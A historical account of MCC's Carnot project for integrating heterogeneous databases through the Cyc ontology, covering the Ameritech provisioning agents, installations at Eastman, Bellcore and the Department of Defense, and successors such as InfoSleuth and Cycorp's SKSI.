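Woelk and colleagues state that if the deletion commits, the lowering should commit too, but their five published rules only require it to start. If the deletion succeeds and the lowering fails on its own, no rule corrects the count. The second rule in the table also uses Klein's "<", and by definition *e*₁ < *e*₂ holds whenever one of the events never happens. Read literally, the rule would abort the lowering after every successful deletion, because the deletion never aborted. Their explanation makes clear that they meant the rule to apply only when the deletion actually aborts, and does so first. They refer to a separate paper by Attie and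 others for the full formal specification.

The Carnot researchers wrote a scheduler that enforces simple relations between events, so that a company could add a new pattern of tasks by stating new rules. Database designers normally implement two-phase commit with a scheduler written for that single pattern.

### The agents built for Ameritech

The largest test of relaxed transactions was at the telephone company Ameritech, where the task was to provide a customer with a DS-1 line, a digital link between two specified points. Staff received the order on paper forms, entered it and checked whether the needed equipment was in place. They then had to assign circuits, configure the switch, create a billing record and schedule the work. Huhns and colleagues reported that this took more than two weeks and involved 48 operations on 16 database systems, with people doing 23 of the operations by hand.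 Singh and colleagues later put the time at "up to two weeks". Younger competitors had more modern systems, and Ameritech wanted to match them without replacing its own.

The Carnot team built a system of four agents:

- The interface agent helped a user complete the order form, checked inventories to estimate a completion date and reported progress.
- The scheduling agent decided which tasks the order required and which of them could run at the same time.
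- The processing agent ran the tasks on the databases and kept different orders from interfering with each other.
- The repairing agent advised on what to do when a task failed: restart it, abort it, compensate for it or clean up after it.

Every agent except the interface agent was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules. The scheduling agent began with a short plan that assumed every task would succeed, and the system changed it only when something went wrong. The response depended on how important the failed task was. If no line was available, the system cancelled the whole order and reversed the billing. If only the billing failed, the order continued and the system tried the billing again later. In the sample rules that Huhns and Singh print, however, a failed billing task aborts the entire order.

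The scheduling agent also recorded the assumptions behind each step, using a technique called truth maintenance. The billing task, for example, was justified only as long as the whole order had not been aborted. When an assumption failed, the agent withdrew every step that depended on it. According to Singh and Huhns, the system could therefore handle sequences that nobody had written out in advance. In their example, billing succeeds on the fifth attempt, the assignment of a local circuit then fails, and the system cancels the bill.

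The agents used different terms, and Carnot translated between them through Cyc, as it did between databases. The scheduling agent called a database operation a `Transaction`, and the repairing agent called it a `DBTransaction`. Two axioms, one for each agent, made these terms equivalent to the same Cyc concept, `DatabaseTransaction`.

Each agent had a mediator, a Rosette actor that handled its messages and translated their terms so that agents could use different vocabularies. When the scheduling agent reported a failed `Transaction`, its mediator changed the term to `DatabaseTransaction` and sent the message through the tree space. The repairing agent's mediator received it and changed the term to `DBTransaction`.

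The same team wrote all four agents, so it could have agreed on one word. Translation through an ontology is more useful when separate groups develop agents independently, which Huhns and colleagues expected in large companies, but the Ameritech system did not test that case. The axioms also handled only part of the translation. Singh and Huhns mention that the team used standard parser-building tools to write separate routines that converted one Ameritech application's output into the format the next one required.

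Huhns and colleagues also conceded that their models described what the agents knew but "not (unfortunately) their dynamics". An axiom could establish that two agents meant the same thing by a transaction, but it could not specify when an agent should send a message or how the recipient should respond. The programmers put that knowledge into each agent's rules, so an agent from another developer would have needed more than a mapping to Cyc to take part.

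The goal was to reduce the time for an order from more than two weeks to less than two hours, but none of the main papers on the system reports how long an order took with the agents. Singh and Huhns list "improved turnaround time" among the benefits but give no figure, and they describe the program as a proof of concept not meant for production use. When they wrote, the team was rebuilding it for a trial at one switching centre, and Ameritech planned to extend it to all its centres if the trial succeeded. Singh and colleagues' retrospective also gives no measured time, though it reports that identifying how information and control moved through the organisation took several person-months, mostly of work by Ameritech's own staff.

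Even a measured improvement would not have shown which part of the design was responsible. The system connected separate databases, ran tasks in parallel and automated manual steps, and each of these changes could save time without Cyc or expert systems. Singh and Huhns accepted that running the schedule did not really require artificial intelligence, but they found AI useful for building a prototype quickly. They argued that conventional planning software would handle failures badly because it would have to compute a whole new schedule after each one, but they did not test this. Huhns and colleagues described their approach as engineering rather than science because they had not investigated any alternative architecture.

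## What the installations showed and what followed Carnot

Besides the Ameritech system, Singh and colleagues describe installations at Eastman Chemical, Bellcore and the US Department of Defense. Each used different parts of Carnot, and Cyc had a smaller role in them than the project's plan would suggest.

### Polymer experiments at Eastman Chemical

Eastman's chemists regularly had to determine the properties of a compound or find one that met certain requirements. Earlier experiments had often already produced the answer, but the company kept its records, some of them 35 years old, in several large, incompatible databases. The research database alone had about 100 tables, with a separate table for each kind of test. Getting an answer often required an expert's help and took days or weeks. Chemists who could not find an earlier result had to repeat the experiment, which could cost several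 thousand dollars.

The Carnot team gave the chemists two ways to search. One was a form connected to LDL++, Carnot's rule-based query language. A chemist could ask, for example, for every compound with 5–10% of ingredient A and 50–67% of ingredient B. The database stored each ingredient of a compound in its own row, so no single row could meet both conditions. LDL++ therefore generated a query that joined the table to itself. In simplified form, it was:

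```
SELECT DISTINCT c1.PEL_ID
FROM TB_COMPOSIT c1, TB_COMPOSIT c2
WHERE c1.PEL_ID = c2.PEL_ID
  AND c1.AMO_CODE = 'A' AND c1.AMOUNT BETWEEN 5 AND 10
  AND c2.AMO_CODE = 'B' AND c2.AMOUNT BETWEEN 50 AND 67
```

Chemists could also type questions in English, using software from KBNL, another MCC project. If a chemist asked for polymers with an elongation of 3.3 and a creep of 4.4, the program first established which measurements the chemist meant. These might be the elongation at which the polymer broke in a chemical resistance test, and its adhesive creep at time 50. The program then wrote a query in its own terms. The DSQTM translated the query into the database's terms with articulation axioms such as this one:

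`KBNL ADHESIVE_CREEP TIME_050 <==> ECC_ADHESIVE_CREEP TIME_050`

ECC stands for Eastman Chemical Company. The right-hand side belongs to a common view that the team wrote for Eastman. Most of the axioms, like this one, only matched one name with another. The team needed the common view because many of the tables dealt with concepts its members did not know. Scripts used the common view to set up the English interface, the LDL++ rules and the DSQTM's dictionaries, so all three described the database consistently, as they would have with any global schema.

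The system was in operation when Singh and colleagues wrote, and work on it was continuing. They don't report how long a query took after the installation. Their diagram also shows connected sales and manufacturing databases, but every query they print runs on the research database alone. The examples show that Carnot could make one difficult database easier to search, but provide little evidence about whether it could combine several.

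### Errors in Bellcore's telephone data

Bellcore wanted to find mistakes in large databases of telephone equipment. Bad data interrupted automated work with unnecessary exceptions and made it harder to serve customers well. The team used LDL++ to state what valid data should look like, and the ESS to reach the databases. Singh and colleagues give simplified examples of the rules:

| Kind of rule | Example |
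|---|---|
| Permitted values | A channel's length must be between 0 and 10 |
| Agreement between columns | If a channel connects to a piece of equipment, it must end where the equipment is |
| Uniqueness | A cable links to only one loop |
| Reference to other data | A loop that links to a cable must have its own entry, possibly in another database |

LDL++ converted the rules into SQL queries, and a graphical program built at Bellcore displayed the results. A person then decided whether each discrepancy was an error and how to fix it. The rules also needed checking, and specifying correctly what counted as valid typically took several attempts.

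Singh and colleagues don't state how many errors the system found or how many of its warnings were false. They don't mention an ontology either, and the system had no obvious need for one because its rules referred directly to channels, loops and cables as Bellcore's databases described them.

### Text and databases at the Department of Defense

Defense analysts searched documents with a commercial program, Verity Topic. A Topic query was a weighted tree of words and phrases associated with a subject. The tree for the MiG-29, a Soviet fighter plane, included the name of its designer, Mikoyan, and terms such as "r73", a missile the plane carries. An article that contained enough of these terms was probably about the MiG-29.

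The analysts also had databases with facts about aircraft and people, but individual staff members maintained them, using different designs, software and hardware. To check an article against these databases, an analyst would have had to learn several schemas and query languages.

Carnot connected the two kinds of source through a common ontology, which had concepts for weapons, fighter aircraft and their designers, with attributes such as price and top speed. Experts used MIST to map both the Topic trees and the database tables to these concepts. When an analyst searched for the MiG-29, Verity retrieved the articles while the DSQTM queried the databases. The DSQTM then combined the results into web pages where the word "MiG29" in an article linked to the plane's price or top speed.

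This installation came closest of the three to Carnot's original plan because it used MIST to relate different kinds of sources to a shared ontology. But Singh and colleagues don't identify that ontology as Cyc, and *The InfoSleuth Project* (Woelk and Tomlinson, 1994), which mentions what appears to be the same application, doesn't name it. Singh and colleagues also give no measurements of how well the searches worked or how much time they saved.

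### How much Cyc contributed

MIST could work with an ontology written in KRBL, the team's own representation tool, so the Department of Defense may have used MIST without Cyc. KRBL represented knowledge in simple frames. It could express relations among more than two things, such as a compound, an ingredient and an amount, and it supported classes whose members were also classes. Programs written in Lisp or C++ could use it. Users had to supply the concepts for the ontology themselves.

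The clearest use of Cyc at a sponsor's site was in Ameritech's agents, where it translated terms between programs that the same team had written. Cyc would probably have been little help at Eastman, because a common-sense knowledge base was unlikely to include adhesive creep at time 50. An integrator would have had to add that concept and many others like it, which would have been worthwhile only if other databases used them too.

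The installations therefore support Carnot's general method much better than its choice of ontology. At Eastman and the Department of Defense, the team used a common description to connect programs or data that used different terms. The team did not compare the effort of mapping to Cyc with the effort of writing a small, purpose-built ontology at any of the three sites.

### The team's verdict and the end of the project

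Singh and colleagues put "success" in quotation marks when they wrote about these applications, which they considered prototypes that would need much more work to reach commercial quality. They found that almost every application required some data cleaning, and that working out what an application should do took a lot of time. They also found standards valuable, even those with no future. Eastman's system, for example, relied on RDA, a database access protocol that vendors had stopped supporting by the time the paper appeared.

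They found mapping schemas to ontologies laborious but often worth the effort, because it helped them understand what an application required. They compared it to data cleaning, applied to the schema instead of the data. This benefit is more modest than the reuse Carnot's designers had promised, but a company can gain it without ever connecting a second database.

A technically good system went into use only if people inside the sponsoring organisation believed in the technology and would commit staff and equipment to it. Such champions were hard to find, particularly at companies that used software but did not sell it. According to Singh and colleagues, these companies would "rightly" have preferred to buy a finished product, and took part in the research when none was available.

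Carnot ended as MCC was reconsidering how to profit from its research. According to Tech Monitor, the consortium had tried since 1990 to earn money by founding companies, but by late 1994 it was returning to shared research. None of its four spin-off companies had been set up to sell Carnot. Evolutionary Technologies, the closest to Carnot in subject, made tools for moving data between dissimilar storage systems. Express Star Services, a small Austin property firm, had just begun using Carnot commercially. It was working with three large accounting and consulting firms on a system for managing buildings, their tenants and reports to investors.

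Carnot did not lead to a lasting product. Singh and colleagues wrote in 1997 that several serious attempts to commercialise it had failed for "a variety of business reasons", which they did not specify. They added that the sponsors had given Carnot some of the best technical reviews of any MCC project. By then Woelk and Tomlinson were at a company called Rosette Webworks, presumably named after the language of the ESS.

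### InfoSleuth and changing sources

MCC replaced Carnot with two projects. Crossflow dealt with changes in business processes, while InfoSleuth inherited Carnot's technology and became a separate project in January 1995. Woelk and Tomlinson designed InfoSleuth for networks such as the internet, where people constantly added new sources and nobody controlled their registration. They compared finding information on such networks to the work of a marketing analyst who doesn't know where a fact is recorded but knows whom to ask. Software agents would take over this work by keeping track of one another's specialities.

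Bayardo, Bohrer and colleagues (1997), of the InfoSleuth team, later argued that projects like Carnot, which integrated a fixed set of databases, neither scaled up nor coped well with sources that kept changing. Keyword search engines could handle the growth of the web but could not search by concept. InfoSleuth was meant to do both. Woelk and Tomasz Ksiezyk, who had worked on Carnot, co-wrote the paper, so they were partly criticising their own earlier work.

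InfoSleuth's main change was to decide which sources to use when a query arrived. Pitts and Fowler, in *InfoSleuth An Emerging Technology for Sharing Distributed Environmental Information*, describe the agents that did this. A query went through these steps:

1. A user agent helped the user write the query in the terms of a domain ontology, which covered only the subject of the application.
2. A query agent asked a broker agent which sources had relevant data.
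3. The broker compared the request with advertisements, in which each source's agent described what it could provide.
4. The query agent divided the query among the agents for those sources, and each translated its part into its own database's terms.
5. The query agent combined the answers.

In InfoSleuth, an agent for the hotel database EUROPE would not advertise information about floors, because the database had none, so the broker could leave EUROPE out of a query about first-floor rooms. Carnot's users had to decide for themselves which databases to leave out. A new hotel database could join InfoSleuth once it had an agent and an advertisement, and a query would still run if one of the databases had disappeared.

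But somebody still had to map each database to the ontology, for example by matching `suitecount` to the right concept. InfoSleuth moved the mapping into the source's own agent, and its brokers did not reduce the work of writing it. Bayardo and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to how Carnot kept track of its sources, not to the work of mapping them.

The team tried the design on EDEN, a pilot project for sharing data on hazardous waste among American and European government agencies. *Agent-Based Semantic Interoperability in InfoSleuth* (Fowler, Nodine and colleagues, 1999) lists nine databases, three of them at MCC. The ontology covered contaminated sites, the wastes that polluted them and cleanup technologies. The team built it independently of the databases so that new sources could use it too, and based it partly on the terms of a European environmental thesaurus.

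The drawback of this independence, Fowler and colleagues observed, is that an ontology abstract enough to accommodate new sources will rarely match any particular database exactly. Some EDEN databases, for example, recorded a chemical's concentration, the depth of the sample and the method of analysis, while others recorded only that the chemical was present. The same problem would have arisen with Carnot's equivalence axioms, and Cyc was much more general than EDEN's ontology.

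Databases could record even identical facts differently. One might list "Mercury", another "quicksilver" and a third the chemical's registry number, 7439-97-6, with or without the dashes. Carnot used value maps for this, while InfoSleuth had separate value-mapping agents that any other agent could call on. These agents could also handle abbreviations and misspellings such as "sulph. acid".

EDEN was a limited test of whether InfoSleuth scaled better than Carnot. The agencies chose the nine databases in advance, and the open web has far more sources. Fowler and colleagues acknowledged that much work remained before officials or citizens could use the system.

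### One ontology or several

By 2001 researchers had built enough of these systems to compare their designs. Wache, Vögele and colleagues, in *Ontology-Based Integration of Information*, examined about 25 of them, including Carnot and InfoSleuth, and distinguished three ways to use ontologies:

| Approach | How sources are described | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | All sources use one global ontology | It is the simplest, and works well when sources view the subject in nearly the same way | A source with a different view or level of detail is hard to fit, and changes in a source may require changes to the ontology |
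| Multiple | Each source has its own ontology | Sources can be added or removed without agreement on common terms | Relating the ontologies to one another is very difficult in practice |
| Hybrid | Each source has its own ontology, built from a shared vocabulary | Sources are easy to add and remain comparable | Existing ontologies are hard to reuse and must be rebuilt from the shared vocabulary |

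Wache and colleagues use the SIMS system as their example of the single-ontology approach and do not categorize Carnot. Buccella, Cechich and Brisaboa, in *Ontology-Based Data Integration Methods*, later classified Carnot as single-ontology because it provided a global view of all its sources. They illustrate the drawback of this approach with an ontology of airports. If one database starts recording flight attendants, somebody has to add a class for them to the global ontology and link it to flights. With multiple ontologies, the change affects only that source's ontology and its links to the others.

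This objection applies less to Cyc, which might already have had a concept for flight attendants, than to the common view the team had written for Eastman's tables. Differences in the level of detail were a problem for both.

Wache and colleagues also doubted that a global ontology was a good language for queries, because users had to learn its structure first. Carnot had largely avoided this problem by letting users query in the terms of a database they already knew.

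The categories don't fit Carnot perfectly. Buccella and colleagues classify a system called KRAFT as hybrid. It had a local ontology for each source and a mapping to a shared one, much like Carnot's separate contexts in Cyc. They classify InfoSleuth as multiple because it could use many ontologies, yet all nine databases in EDEN mapped to a common one. In practice, InfoSleuth's designers still relied on a single ontology within an application, but one much smaller than Cyc.

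### Later work by Huhns, Singh and Cycorp

Huhns moved to the University of South Carolina and Singh to North Carolina State University, and both continued to work on agents. In *Information Management for Cooperative Engineering*, they described agents that worked together by using models of themselves and of their local databases or other resources. They had proposed the same design at MCC in 1994 and summarized it in much the same way.

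Huhns also continued to develop ontology tools. In *Ontology Tools for Semantic Reconciliation in Distributed Heterogeneous Information Environments* (1999), Mahalingam and Huhns presented the Java Ontology Editor (JOE) and named Carnot, MIST and Cyc among the earlier work. JOE displayed an ontology as a diagram of things, their attributes and the relations between them. Users could click on parts of the diagram to build a query, which JOE converted to SQL. For example, they could request the ages of all patients named Johnson who had cancer and lived in Columbia.

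Mahalingam and Huhns intended JOE for hospitals and clinics that stored similar information in different ways. They planned to write one ontology of healthcare and have agents translate queries for each institution, so that nobody would have to rebuild the existing systems. Carnot had the same aim, but Mahalingam and Huhns used an ontology of a single field. MIST's users had also had difficulty finding concepts in Cyc's very large ontology. To make this easier, JOE let users search for a concept by name, hide parts of the diagram or magnify a small area of it.

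Cyc's developers later returned to working with databases. By 2002, Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc from MCC, was working on a system called Structured Knowledge Source Integration. Masters describes in *Structured Knowledge Source Integration and its applications to information fusion* how the system connected databases, spreadsheets and websites to Cyc. Each source had at least two contexts. One held the rules for translating the source's structure, and another gave access to its contents as statements in Cyc's language.

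Masters's example is a database about killings by the Russian mafia. One record has the identification number 619, "Aleksandr" in the column `SURNAME`, "Fogel" in `LASTNAME` and the number 198 for the country of residence. The system translated this into three statements: person 619 has the given name Aleksandr, has the last name Fogel and lives in Russia. A program that matched columns by name would probably have misread `SURNAME`, so a person had to know what the column contained.

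Cyc could then answer questions that combined this database with others. In a demonstration, Cycorp's staff asked which people in the first database had nicknames that were also film titles, and Cyc checked the nicknames against an online film database. The answers included Fogel, whose nickname was "The Fox". Because Cyc's ontology was general, it could relate both databases to concepts it already had, whereas an ontology of organised crime would not need to cover films.

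The design closely resembles Carnot's, but Cycorp did not necessarily take it from there, since contexts were already part of Cyc. Carnot used Cyc mainly to translate queries. Cycorp's system went further by letting Cyc reason with the contents of a database as if they were part of its own knowledge. But Cycorp was still only planning a graphical tool to help users map their own databases, the job for which Carnot's team had built MIST.
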